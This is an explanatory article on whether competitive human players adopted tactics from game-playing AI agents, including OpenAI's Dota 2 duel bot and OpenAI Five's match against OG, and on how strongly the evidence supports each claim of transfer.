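# What players of competitive video games have learned from game-playing AI

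## How players can learn from a game-playing AI, and what would show it

Since the late 2010s, researchers have built AI programs that play competitive video games at or near the level of professionals. These programs, called agents, play the game themselves, choosing one action after another. They have played against top players in Dota 2, where two teams of five heroes attack each other's base, in StarCraft II, where each player runs an economy and an army, and in the racing game Gran Turismo. Some agents used tactics that good human players had overlooked or rejected, and some players tried to adopt those tactics. Researchers have measured how human play in Go and chess changed after strong AI programs appeared, but there is less evidence for video games, and much of it consists of people saying that play changed.

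### Self-play

Most of these agents learn largely through self-play, improving by playing against current and past copies of themselves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic loop. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action and is in practice a neural network. It plays many games against its own latest version. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely, and the adjusted version becomes the next opponent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, describes this as a moving curriculum, in which the learner meets weak opponents early and stronger ones as it improves. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, an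 agent for the board game Stratego, played 163 million games against itself before it beat a four-time world champion 15 games to one, with four draws.

Agents start training from different points. OpenAI (2018) reported that its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, began with random settings and played 180 years' worth of games every day. In the first games, its heroes walked aimlessly around the map. After several hours they were gathering gold and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several days they followed basic human strategies. Later still, all five heroes coordinated their attacks.

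Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, to imitate recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone placed the agent above 84% of ranked players. They started this way because random exploration would almost never find the thousands of correct steps needed to, for example, build an air force and use it well. During the self-play that followed, they penalized the agent when its choices strayed from the imitated ones. Some of AlphaStar's tactics may therefore have come from human players.

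No coach told either agent that a move was bad style, so a strange move became more likely if it led to reward. But people influenced what counted as reward. OpenAI rewarded its agent for winning, and also for gold, kills and other figures that human players track. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) think these rewards probably influenced how the agent played. People also wrote the scripts that decided which items the heroes bought.

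### Tactics outside the metagame

Players use "metagame" to mean the currently standard strategies and their counters. (Game theorists use it to mean a game in which each move is the choice of an entire policy.) A metagame is mostly sound because it reflects what many players have learned by losing. But it also discourages players from exploring unusual tactics, since anyone who tries one loses games while learning it, and in a team game so do their teammates.

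Noam Brown led the team behind Libratus, a poker agent that beat top professionals in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes at length an interview in which Brown recalls that strong players had long ignored overbets, bets larger than the pot, because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, and the experts would spend minutes deciding what to do.

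An agent can learn ordinary play before it develops an unusual style. David Silver of DeepMind, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says that the Go agent AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner patterns that Go players study and later replaced some of them with its own.

A laboratory task shows the same order of events on a small scale. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had people and a learning program choose routes through small networks. The best route began with three losses and then reached links worth 400 points each. People chose routes with three losses less often than they would have by choosing at random, and in the groups without machines only one participant in 600 found the best strategy unaided. The program also settled on the short-sighted strategy at first, but it reliably found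 the best one after 20,000 practice rounds, which took about five minutes. The task had no opponent, so this was not self-play, but the program had the same advantage of being able to make far more bad attempts than a person can.

### Tactics that work only against copies

An AI that trains against copies of itself can keep beating its predecessors without getting better overall. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, and strategic cycles often arise in poker and StarCraft as well. Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (2019) describes such a cycle, in which an agent that prefers rock gives way to one that plays paper, then to one that plays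 scissors, and eventually to one that plays rock again.

Most real games seem to have both overall differences in skill and cycles in which strategies beat one another in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) compare the shape of these games to an upright top. Height represents overall skill, and the width at each height represents the cycles among strategies of that strength. They argue that this structure is why an agent needs to train against a whole population of opponents.

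Developers have several ways to give an agent a varied pool of opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to play against a wide range of opponents. Another method selects difficult opponents more often. In one variant that Zhang and colleagues describe, the chance of facing an old version is proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the probability that the agent beats it. With *p* = 2, the agent faces a version it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten. These methods help, but they do not guarantee that any opponent in the pool plays like a human. Vinyals and colleagues warn that strategies from self-play may not be effective against people.

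In March 2017, OpenAI's first agent beat other bots but played poorly against humans until OpenAI began to vary the units' health, speed and starting level during training. Later, training also taught the agent a mistake that a human team could have copied. Its five heroes grouped together in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fought anyone who came along. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap because it helped in the short term but did more harm in the long term, as the team gave up the resources of the other lanes.

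The rules can mislead as well. OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once, and a tactic can win under such rules because its counter is missing. Another factor is execution demand, the speed, precision or coordination that a tactic needs to work. OpenAI Five received all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to see it. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, against roughly 250 for a typical human reaction to something seen. The human figure comes from laboratory settings, and Berner and colleagues think people react more slowly during a Dota game.

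### From the agent's games to human games

For a tactic to pass from an agent to human players, several things have to happen in order:

1. The agent uses the tactic in a game that people can see.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone works out why it wins.
4. A human player tries it against other humans.
5. Other players copy it.

Transfer means that at least one human player has taken a tactic from an agent and used it against other humans, while adoption means that many players use the tactic regularly.

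Players may fail to learn a tactic from an agent because they never notice it. An agent plays nearly all of its games in training, and the developer may show the public only a handful. Even in a public game, observers may mistake the tactic for a blunder, as some did at first with move 37 of the Go agent AlphaGo, or they may lack the information to recognise it. At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the professionals this missing information in a log of every hand Libratus had held, including those that poker normally keeps hidden.

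Working out why a tactic wins is harder. An agent like OpenAI Five doesn't explain its actions. It takes thousands of them in a game, and the one a commentator notices may have been irrelevant to the result, or even a mistake. Copying a tactic without understanding it also does little good. In poker, according to Brown, an overbet works only in the right spots and with the right balance of hands.

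A player who understands a tactic may still choose not to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances between European powers, played against Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version in which players may not talk. As Germany, the agent built fleets and left its western border open to France, and most French players did not attack. In the account that Dharna and colleagues print, Zijlstra says he has adopted a scaled-down form of the agent's play. When under attack, he now pushes for regions that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia, before he defends his home. He does not use the full German opening because, although he suspects it would raise his average result, he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. In a fast video game, a player may also fail to adopt a tactic because it is too hard to execute, or because the developer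 has released a patch, an update that changes the rules or the strength of units, characters or items.

How widely players copy a tactic depends on whether they can see that it is better. Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's strategy to last among people: humans rarely find it themselves, they can learn it and pass it on, and its advantage is easy to recognise. Their experiment met all three. Participants saw the average scores of earlier players and chose whom to imitate, and 86.7% picked the highest scorer available. Even so, six of the 15 groups that started with machines among their members lost the strategy over the following generations. In their simulations, strategies that were hard to pass on failed to spread, and random variation in rewards made this worse.

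Competitive games have plenty of random variation. If a tactic raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, it takes a few thousand games to tell the improvement from luck, and by then opponents may have found a counter.

### Beating an agent, and software that does not play

Learning from an agent differs from learning to beat it, though people often confuse the two. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. Berner and colleagues counted 7,257 games, of which 29 teams won 42. Those teams had evidently found something that worked against OpenAI Five, but their wins don't show that it would work against people. An earlier episode suggests that such knowledge can be narrow. A test player was consistently beating OpenAI's one-on-one bot, but started to lose after the company added more variation to the bot's training. The two kinds of learning can overlap.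 Zijlstra's new emphasis on safe regions also helped him keep pace with Diplodocus in a tournament.

An agent's rating is also an incomplete measure of how hard it is to beat. AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that those games do not directly measure how well opponents could exploit the agent if they played it repeatedly.

Statistics software that uses AI can help to change how a team works, but it does not play the game and find tactics itself. *AI渗透电竞* ("AI permeates esports"; Liu Xiaojie, 2026) describes the tools that the software company SAP has developed with the esports club Team Liquid. They include a program that helps to evaluate the choice of heroes before a match, a dashboard that covers more than 190,000 official matches, and an analysis of what players say to each other over their headsets. According to SAP's Thomas Esser, the voice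 analysis showed that three Korean players sometimes fell back into Korean under pressure, which their Argentine and American teammates could not fully follow. This happened much less after English training.

A review engine scores a player's moves and shows better ones. If the better moves come from the program's own play, a person who studies them is learning from an agent, so the engine can belong with the agents.

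### Four grades of evidence

Claims that players learned from an agent rest on evidence of very different strength.

- Testimony is a player's or developer's statement that play changed, without a count of games. Brown's remark that overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes poker is testimony, from someone who knows the game well and also built the agent.
- One documented use is a recorded game in which a particular player uses the tactic against humans, with some reason to think that it came from the agent. Zijlstra's account of his own play would reach this grade if the records of his games accompanied it.
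- A count of adoption gives the number of players who use the tactic, or the share of games in which it appears. It shows how common the tactic is and leaves open where the players got it.
- A before-and-after comparison measures human play on both sides of an AI's release, at best with a control group that the AI could not have influenced.

Brinkmann and colleagues assigned people at random to groups with and without machines. In 14 of the 15 groups without machines, nobody found the best strategy, so it is hard to explain its spread in the other groups by anything but the machines. Professional play has no such control group, because the same season can't be played both with and without the AI match.

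A tactic can become more common after an AI uses it even if players did not learn it from the AI. Suppose an agent beats a champion team on 1 March, and in every game it sends two heroes to the middle lane, where human teams usually send one. Professional teams did this in 40 of 500 games in February (8%) and in 100 of 500 in April (20%). On 10 March, however, a patch made the middle lane more profitable. In the same month, one team signed two players who had played this way for years. A team in another region had also been winning with the tactic since January, before anyone had seen the agent use it. Any of these could explain part of the rise, and together they could explain all of it.

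The same complications arise in real games. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that Dota 2 was updated about every two weeks, so almost any comparison of the months before and after an AI match will include a patch. Players and AI can also discover the same strategy independently. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, the side lane that is easier for a team to defend, to control the opponent's. It had learned without any human games, but professionals had worked out the same strategy over the previous few years, and it was already the prevailing one. If OpenAI Five had appeared a few years earlier, people might well have credited it with the idea.

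In the invented case, weekly counts could help show whether the agent or the patch caused the rise, if they separated teams that had practised against the agent or studied its games from teams that had not. A rise mainly among the first group would suggest that they learned it from the agent. The evidence would be stronger if those teams also copied an odd detail that the patch did not encourage, such as the minute at which the second hero leaves the lane. If all the teams changed at about the same rate from 10 March onwards, the patch would be the better explanation.

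## The Dota 2 duel bot of 2017 as a training partner

OpenAI's first agent to beat professional Dota 2 players could only play one-on-one. It beat several of the best players in August 2017 at The International, the game's annual championship. Professionals then practised against it for months, so they had a much better chance to learn from it than an audience has at a single show match.

### The duel

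In a duel, two players fight over only the middle lane, and the first to kill the opponent twice or destroy the opponent's first tower wins. For the bot's stage match, the organisers also banned some items that help players recover health and mana, according to Kotaku's *An AI Is Beating Some Of The Best Dota Players*. Both sides played the hero Shadow Fiend. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* notes that the bot could not play any other.

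Much of a duel is about creeps, computer-controlled soldiers that march down the lane in waves. A player earns gold by landing the killing blow, or "last hit", on an enemy creep. Players can also kill their own side's weakened creeps to deny the opponent that gold. Shadow Fiend needs last hits more than most heroes do because each kill also strengthens his attacks, according to Liquipedia's *Shadow Fiend*. A player who falls behind therefore has a harder time getting the next last hit.

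The first contest is creep blocking, which begins before the two waves meet. Players can slow their own creeps by walking back and forth in front of them, so that the fight takes place nearer their own tower and the opponent has to come further forward.

Shadow Fiend attacks mainly with three spells called razes, each of which strikes a circle of ground at a fixed distance straight ahead of him. In the current version of the game, the distances are 200, 450 and 700 units and each circle has a radius of 250, so an enemy 450 units away is just within reach of all three. A raze takes 0.55 seconds to cast, which gives an alert opponent time to step aside. Shadow Fiend can also start the motion and cancel it before the spell takes effect.

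### What people supplied

OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017), published on the day of the stage match, that its bot had learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating anyone. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-backed startup comprehensively defeats world's best Dota 2 gamers* quotes a similar statement from the event that the team had not hard-coded any strategy.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, gives a fuller and more complicated account. The team rewarded the bot for health and last hits as well as for winning, and gave it a list of a few dozen item builds, meaning sets of items to buy during the game. The team also trained the creep block separately, because creep blocking happens before the opponent appears.

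The creep block may even have begun as imitation. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said he had first trained a network to copy human players from recorded games. It learned the movements without their purpose, and would zigzag down the lane with no creeps behind it. After he got it to block fairly reliably, a colleague improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward. This account seems to conflict with OpenAI's statements that the bot used no imitation and no human replays. Mineski's *TI7* (2017) called the bot's block against Dendi perfect, but if Brockman is right, a player who copied it would have been copying a human technique that the bot had refined.

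### The matches of August 2017

The bot improved quickly over the summer. In early June it beat a tester with a rating of 1,500, which is higher than the ratings of only 15% of players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester rated 7,500, a level that 99.99% of players do not reach. A month later it played professionals, with these results according to OpenAI:

| August 2017 | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's result |
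|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7th | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7th | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9th | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10th | SumaiL | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 11th | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The ratings are for the full game, so they are only a rough guide to duelling. OpenAI considered SumaiL the best duelist in the world, although Arteezy's rating was higher. SumaiL called the new version unbeatable, but he won two out of three games against the version from the day before. The bot these players faced changed overnight, and some of its habits did not last long.

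One of those habits was a trick in the first wave of creeps. On the Wednesday, a few hours before Arteezy arrived, OpenAI found that the latest version was needlessly losing health at the start of the game. The semi-professional tester thought it was broken and went in for an easy kill. Brockman recalled that the tester lost five times before working out how to punish it. The bot had learned to look weak so that its opponent would attack, and then to turn and fight. Brockman considered this a bad strategy against a really strong player, so anyone who copied that version would have copied a mistake. OpenAI used Monday's version for the first wave that afternoon and kept training the new one, which learned to counter the trick and stopped using it.

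### An early wand and hidden razes

Pajkatt won his game on the Monday with a magic wand, an item that players did not usually buy so early. The wand stores a charge whenever a visible enemy nearby uses an ability, and the player can later spend all the charges at once. Each charge restores 15 health and 15 mana in the current version, according to Dota Coach's *Magic Wand*. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and healed himself with the wand and other items. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an early wand.

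OpenAI added Pajkatt's build to the list, and the team worked until six in the morning on this and other changes. From then on, the bot sometimes bought an early wand in training and sometimes faced an opponent with one, so it learned from a human player's new idea.

By Thursday the bot was casting razes from out of its opponent's sight. SumaiL pointed this out to the developers, who had not known that a wand gains no charge from an ability if the caster is out of sight. A raze strikes a patch of ground, so Shadow Fiend does not need to be in the enemy's view to use it. At current values, a first-level raze does 90 damage before the target's resistance, and a wand charge restores 15 health and 15 mana. By hiding, the bot prevented its opponent from recovering about a sixth of the damage and a fifth of the mana needed for a raze in reply.

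The rule was new to OpenAI, but it had been in the game for more than five years when the bot began to exploit it. Any player could have read it on the Dota 2 Wiki, which includes it in the change history of the magic stick, the cheaper item that players upgrade into the wand. The list runs from newest to oldest, and the rule appears below a change that Valve's *Product Update* (2012) announced in January of that year.

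Pajkatt may have indirectly caused the bot to hide its razes. Hiding them denies charges only to an opponent who has a stick or wand, and the bot faced early wands only after Monday night. This is a guess based on the order of events, because OpenAI did not say when the habit first appeared. OpenAI also did not report that SumaiL or anyone else later used the trick against a human.

### Faked razes

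The bot also learned to start a raze and cancel it, which made the opponent dodge an attack that never came. The Verge's *Did Elon Musk’s AI champ destroy humans at video games?* compares this to a feint in boxing, and Vice's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Bot Defeats Top Dota 2 Player at the International* describes how it fooled Dendi. Human players already knew the technique, and Mineski's report said the bot cancelled its animations as a professional would.

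Humans could not copy the bot's speed. OpenAI later gave its reaction time as 67 milliseconds, compared with roughly 250 for a person in a laboratory. If a raze takes 550 milliseconds to cast, the bot has about 480 left to walk away and a person has about 300, so the person has less time to wait and see whether the raze is real. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, written when the bot appeared, Irpan guessed that its main advantages were precise movement and exact knowledge of every health bar. Both are matters of execution that help with last hits as much as with razes. The bot made about as many actions per minute as an average player, so it did not win by issuing more commands.

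### Two attempts to copy the bot

Dendi tried to copy the bot in the middle of their match. He played the first game cautiously, and by the third minute the bot had twice as many last hits and was attacking his tower. Before the second game, Kotaku reported, he said he would try the bot's strategy of pushing the lane early. He traded blows with the bot straight away, had to retreat, died within about two minutes, and then resigned.

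Dendi's attempt to copy the bot's tactic is on video, and he said in advance what he was copying, so the link to the bot is unusually clear. It does not count as transfer, because he used the tactic against the bot itself. His failure is weak evidence against the tactic, because he had seen it for only one game and was using it against the opponent that had practised it most.

The semi-professional tester had far more experience with the bot. He had played hundreds of games against it over about two months when OpenAI had him play Arteezy to see how he compared. Arteezy was ahead for the whole game and beat him to each last hit by about half a second. The tester then tried a strategy that the bot always used against him. According to Brockman, he drove Arteezy away from his tower while keeping items in reserve to restore his own health, and then went in for the kill. The middle of Brockman's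 description is unclear because the transcript has "triple wave", which could mean three waves of creeps or be a mishearing of "triple raze". Brockman said that the strategy worked, but neither his account nor OpenAI's post includes the game's result.

Arteezy said afterwards that another professional, Paparazi, had once used the same strategy against him, though it was not common, so the bot had not invented it. Brockman presented the episode as an example of non-obvious strategies that a machine can discover and people can learn. It is better evidence that people can learn such strategies from a machine than that a machine can discover them. The tester said he got the strategy from the bot, and he had lost to it often enough to know it well. If Paparazi's use of it had been better known, the tester might have learned it from a person instead.

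Among reports about the bot, this comes closest to a documented case of transfer, because it has a named opponent, a particular game and a stated source for the tactic. But the details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in the story, and they concern a single surprise in a game that the tester was otherwise losing. Given Arteezy's remark, even if the strategy had become common in 2018, some players could have learned it from Paparazi, or from whoever taught him, rather than from the bot.

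### Beating the bot by any means

OpenAI also let visitors to The International play the bot, on about 50 computers. They played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI sorted their successful methods into three groups:

- **Creep pulling.** The player runs behind the bot's first tower and gets its newly spawned creeps to give chase, again and again. Dozens of creeps end up following the player around the map, and without their support the bot eventually loses its tower.
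- **Two cheap items.** Orb of venom and wind lace make the player much faster than the bot at level one, which is enough for a quick first kill. The player then has to use this lead to get a second.
- **Razes at level one.** Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot by landing three to five razes in quick succession at the very start.

Other ideas failed, such as trying to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the animals that carry items to heroes. The bot had beaten several professionals (Irpan, 2019). Arteezy lost ten games in a row to it, but players rated well below him found ways to win. They had many more attempts between them and did not care whether they won in a normal way.

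Most of this did not help much against people. Andreas Theodorou, a games researcher at the University of Bath, told The Verge that the winning players had used offbeat strategies that would not have troubled a human. The level-one razes are an exception, since they take a lot of skill and would also kill a human player's hero. Szymon Sidor, who worked on the bot, said that professionals were not very interested in exploits and mostly wanted to get better at the game.

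### Practice after the tournament

One of the professionals first reacted by telling the team that the bot was stupid and that he would never use it. Another, who had beaten it, also called it useless at first, but five or ten minutes later he said it would improve his practice a lot. Sidor and Brockman told these stories without naming the players.

By November 2017, several professionals were playing the bot regularly, some of them on live streams. One had played hundreds of games and was winning 20% of them by Brockman's estimate, or perhaps 30% by Sidor's. Sidor said this player had become essentially as good as the bot at its own style of play, rather than finding an exploit. Brockman said people generally could not beat the bot at first but became quite good after enough games. Even a rough win rate is better evidence of learning than a player's opinion, though a player could raise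 it just by learning to predict this one opponent.

Arteezy is the only named professional whose account describes what practice with the bot did for his play in general, and this account is also reported by Brockman. When Brockman asked whether the bot had changed his style, Arteezy said it had helped him focus more. Brockman's explanation was that last hitting had become so routine for Arteezy that it no longer took up his attention. Arteezy did not mention a new tactic. A player could get the same benefit from any partner who punished every missed last hit, though no human did so as reliably.

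In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that dozens of professionals had trained with the bot in the months after the tournament. It also reported the view of Blitz, by then a professional commentator, that the bot had changed how people thought about duels: it played at a fast pace, and everyone had since adapted to keep up. OpenAI's figure counts the professionals who practised with the bot, not those who played differently afterwards. Blitz's testimony deserves some weight, because he knew the professional scene well and had lost to the bot himself. But he had expected the change from the start, and someone who expects a change is more likely to see one. Peng's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) quotes him as predicting after his defeat that "this is going to change how people play 1v1".

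The game also changed during those ten months. According to the Dota 2 Wiki, version 7.07, released at the end of October 2017, added two heroes and redesigned every hero's talents, the bonuses that players choose as they gain levels. The first talents arrive at level ten, so they would have mattered little in a duel that ended early. But the patch also altered some heroes' abilities, which could have changed the pace of duels between them.

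Blitz's claim would be fairly easy to test. Some tournaments include duels, and recordings show when each kill happened and when the tower fell, so anyone could compare players who had trained with the bot and players who had not, before and after the October patch. OpenAI was well placed to look for related changes in the full game, where the middle lane also begins as a contest over creeps, because it had downloaded 5.8 million games between expert players by August 2017. It published no counts from duels or full games alongside Blitz's remark.

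## OpenAI Five and the world champions OG

OpenAI Five played the team version of Dota 2, in which five heroes divide the map, the gold and the fighting among themselves. This left much more room for unfamiliar strategies than the 2017 bot had in its duels. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Observers noticed that it constantly moved its heroes between lanes, let support heroes have more gold and experience than human teams do, and spent gold to revive dead heroes early in the game. One of OG's players said afterwards that the AI had changed his mind about how to play. Four months later OG won the world championship again and, according to a popular story, did it by playing like the AI.

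### From defeat in Vancouver to the match against OG

A copy of the same neural network controlled each of the team's five heroes. The network learned entirely by self-play, and OpenAI (2019) put its total experience at about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. But OpenAI wrote rules by hand for which items the heroes bought, which abilities they improved and what the courier did, and Berner and colleagues thank a writer of Dota guides for the item builds.

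OpenAI spent several weeks training the agent to play as many as 25 heroes, up from 17, but with the added heroes it reached only about the 95th percentile of players, which was too weak for a match against professionals.

Berner and colleagues list these results against strong teams:

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
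| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | A team of Chinese stars | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

In August 2018 the agent's three wins each took less than 25 minutes, and its five losses each took more than 35. By October it could win long games too, and two of its three wins over Team Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes.

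The choice of heroes could also decide a game. On 5 August, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for the agent's third game. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and it lost.

A special rule had encouraged the agent's early style. Until a few days before The International in Vancouver, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. In the normal game at that time, the whole team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the extra couriers kept bringing healing items, so heroes could go on attacking when they would otherwise have had to retreat. OpenAI thought that the agent mainly needed more training, and did not blame the change to a shared courier for the two defeats in Vancouver.

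OpenAI then trained the same agent for eight more months. It measured a 99.9% win rate for the April version against the August version, but the test used the newer patch, which only the April version had trained on.

### The two games

OG were no longer clearly the best team in the world. Irpan noted that one ranking placed them 11th at the time, but he did not think this mattered much because the agent had also beaten other professional teams.

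For the first game, OG chose an unusual line-up. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* explains that OG hoped to exploit the agent's weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play. After OG's first pick, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The plan worked at first, and OG killed several of the agent's heroes in quick succession at about five minutes. At about 18 minutes, the agent killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its team in the middle lane and estimated its chance of winning at 95%. OG held out for another 20 minutes.

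The second game took less than 21 minutes. According to Player.One's *AI sweeps TI8 champion OG Dota 2*, OG did little to stop the agent's usual aggression.

### Moving between lanes

Human teams usually assign heroes to lanes at the start and leave most of them there for the first part of the game. Dotabuff, a Dota 2 statistics site, analysed both games and found that the agent started looking for chances to attack in other lanes as soon as a hero reached level three. It sent whichever hero could make an attack succeed, even one that human teams would leave alone to collect gold.

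Suppose each side has two heroes in a side lane, and the agent moves a third hero there from the other side lane, giving it three heroes against two. One hero stays behind in the lane the third hero left and collects the experience from dying enemy creeps, so the team loses little by the move. A successful kill usually earns more gold than the teleport scroll costs. The attackers can then move on and outnumber the enemy in another lane.

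If the move fails, the travelling hero has given up gold and experience for nothing. People find it hard to estimate the odds, but the agent had practised such decisions for thousands of years of game time. OpenAI had not rewarded it for moving around. At some stage of training, OpenAI had assigned lanes to each hero at random and penalised heroes for leaving them, to stop all five from crowding into one lane.

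At least one human team had played this way before. Dotabuff points to CDEC, which came second at The International in 2015. Its star player, Agressif, moved constantly between lanes, often playing Gyrocopter, a hero the agent also used in both games against OG. CDEC did this in the full game and without a machine's coordination, so the tactic was not beyond human players.

### Sharing gold and experience

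Professional teams divide their heroes into cores and supports. Cores get most of the gold and experience because they gain the most from expensive items. Supports protect them, buy items for the team, and may still be at level three after ten minutes. OpenAI Five spread its resources more evenly, so all five heroes were ready to fight.

Sharing gold among the heroes can win games in the first 15 or 20 minutes because the team can build an attack around any of them, and the opponent can't stop it by killing one rich core. Dotabuff also thought that OpenAI Five's heroes had more total experience than OG's, but it judged this from the heroes' levels because the broadcast did not show the totals.

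OpenAI's reward scheme may explain some of the sharing. Berner and colleagues used a setting called team spirit, written τ, to decide how much of each hero's reward went to its teammates. If a hero earned a reward ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

*r* = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

A hero that gained 100 gold earned a reward of 0.6, before some other adjustments. The hero kept all of it when τ was 0, while all five heroes received 0.12 each when τ was 1. OpenAI started with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. By the end, 100 gold for a support earned the agent the same reward as 100 gold for a core, even when the core would have made better use of it.

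The agent also received a reward for winning, so it still had a reason to give gold to the heroes who could use it best. Berner and colleagues report that as it improved, it began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. Dotabuff also found that the gap between rich and poor heroes grew during each game, but stayed smaller than in human teams. On this evidence, the agent struck a different balance between cores and supports than human teams do, though training moved it closer to theirs.

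### Early buybacks

A dead hero normally has to wait before returning to the game, but the player can pay gold to bring the hero back at once, which is called a buyback. The player then can't buy back again for eight minutes, according to WIN.gg's *How does buyback work*. Professionals therefore tend to save buybacks for a fight that could decide the game.

From about level nine, OpenAI Five bought back most of its heroes as soon as they died, even when no important fight was under way. A revived hero would often teleport away to collect gold and experience from neutral creeps in the jungle between the lanes. Dotabuff notes that this is usually a sign of frustration in a human player. But it kept the agent's experience high, let it push the lanes forward and nearly always left it with five heroes available for a fight.

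Valve introduced a new buyback formula with patch 7.11 in March 2018, and it seems still to have applied in April 2019:

cost = 100 + net worth / 13

Net worth is the value of a hero's gold and items. The next table compares two invented teams, each worth 30,000 gold. One gives most of its gold to two cores, and the other shares it more evenly.

| Hero | Net worth in the uneven team | Buyback cost | Net worth in the even team | Buyback cost |
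|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 12,000 | 1,023 | 7,500 | 677 |
| Second | 8,000 | 715 | 6,500 | 600 |
| Third | 5,000 | 485 | 6,000 | 562 |
| Fourth | 3,000 | 331 | 5,200 | 500 |
| Poorest | 2,000 | 254 | 4,800 | 469 |
| Whole team | 30,000 | 2,808 | 30,000 | 2,808 |

The even team's richest hero pays 346 gold less for a buyback than the uneven team's richest hero, a saving of about a third. The even team's supports pay more, however, and reviving all five heroes costs the same in both teams. But all five of the even team's heroes are worth reviving, while the uneven team's poorest hero, who costs only 254 gold to revive, adds little to a fight.

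The extra gold a hero earns by returning early rarely covers the cost of a buyback at this stage. Suppose the third hero of the even team has 30 seconds left to wait and would earn 400 gold a minute. Buying back costs 562 gold and lets the hero earn an extra 200. The other 362 has to come from something else, such as saving a tower or winning a fight that the team would have lost without a fifth hero.

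A year before the match, patch 7.11 had also made early buybacks more attractive to human teams. It removed a penalty that reduced a player's gold income for a while after a buyback. It also changed the price. The old price depended on the hero's level and the length of the game, so a rich core paid no more than a poor support of the same level. Dot Esports pointed out that buybacks now cost wealthy cores significantly more, and GosuGamers, comparing the old and new prices for all five positions, found that supports paid less. Professionals who kept saving their buybacks may have been following a habit from the older rules.

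It is less clear that the agent had found the best time to use buybacks. OpenAI controlled them with hand-written rules until December 2018, and Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik for a strategy for saving gold for buybacks. When OpenAI first let the network decide, it used buybacks so badly that its overall play suffered. OpenAI then gave it control gradually, starting with a small share of the training games. The agent's measured strength rose sharply at about this time, but OpenAI also moved to a major new version of Dota that month, so the rise can't be credited to buybacks.

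Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the early buybacks were not very surprising, because the AI generally favoured short-term gains. Details of the training support this explanation. By the end of training, the agent discounted future rewards over a 14-minute horizon, so a reward eight minutes away counted for about 56% of an immediate one. The agent therefore valued having a buyback available later in the game less than a person who cares only about winning would. OpenAI also rewarded the agent for gaining gold and did not take the reward back when it spent the gold. A revived hero could start earning rewards again straight away, while the price of the buyback mattered only through its effect on the rest of the game.

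### What OG's players said

In *Jerax*, a LiquidDota interview about the match, Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka said that humans should question the habit of having cores collect gold while supports do not, because it was not always right. If all five heroes had their items before the team fought together, he said, an opponent could no longer win by shutting down one of them.

When the interviewer asked JerAx what he might add to his own game, he mentioned the agent's attention to towers and other objectives, its teamwork, and a broader view of what supports and cores should do. He said "the AI has convinced me there are better ways of playing Dota". In the same answer, he said he had long believed that human teams distributed their resources badly.

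JerAx's statement is good evidence that the match strengthened an opinion he already held. He played support, so he had a reason to welcome an argument for giving supports more gold. He was also describing what he might try, not something he had already done against another team.

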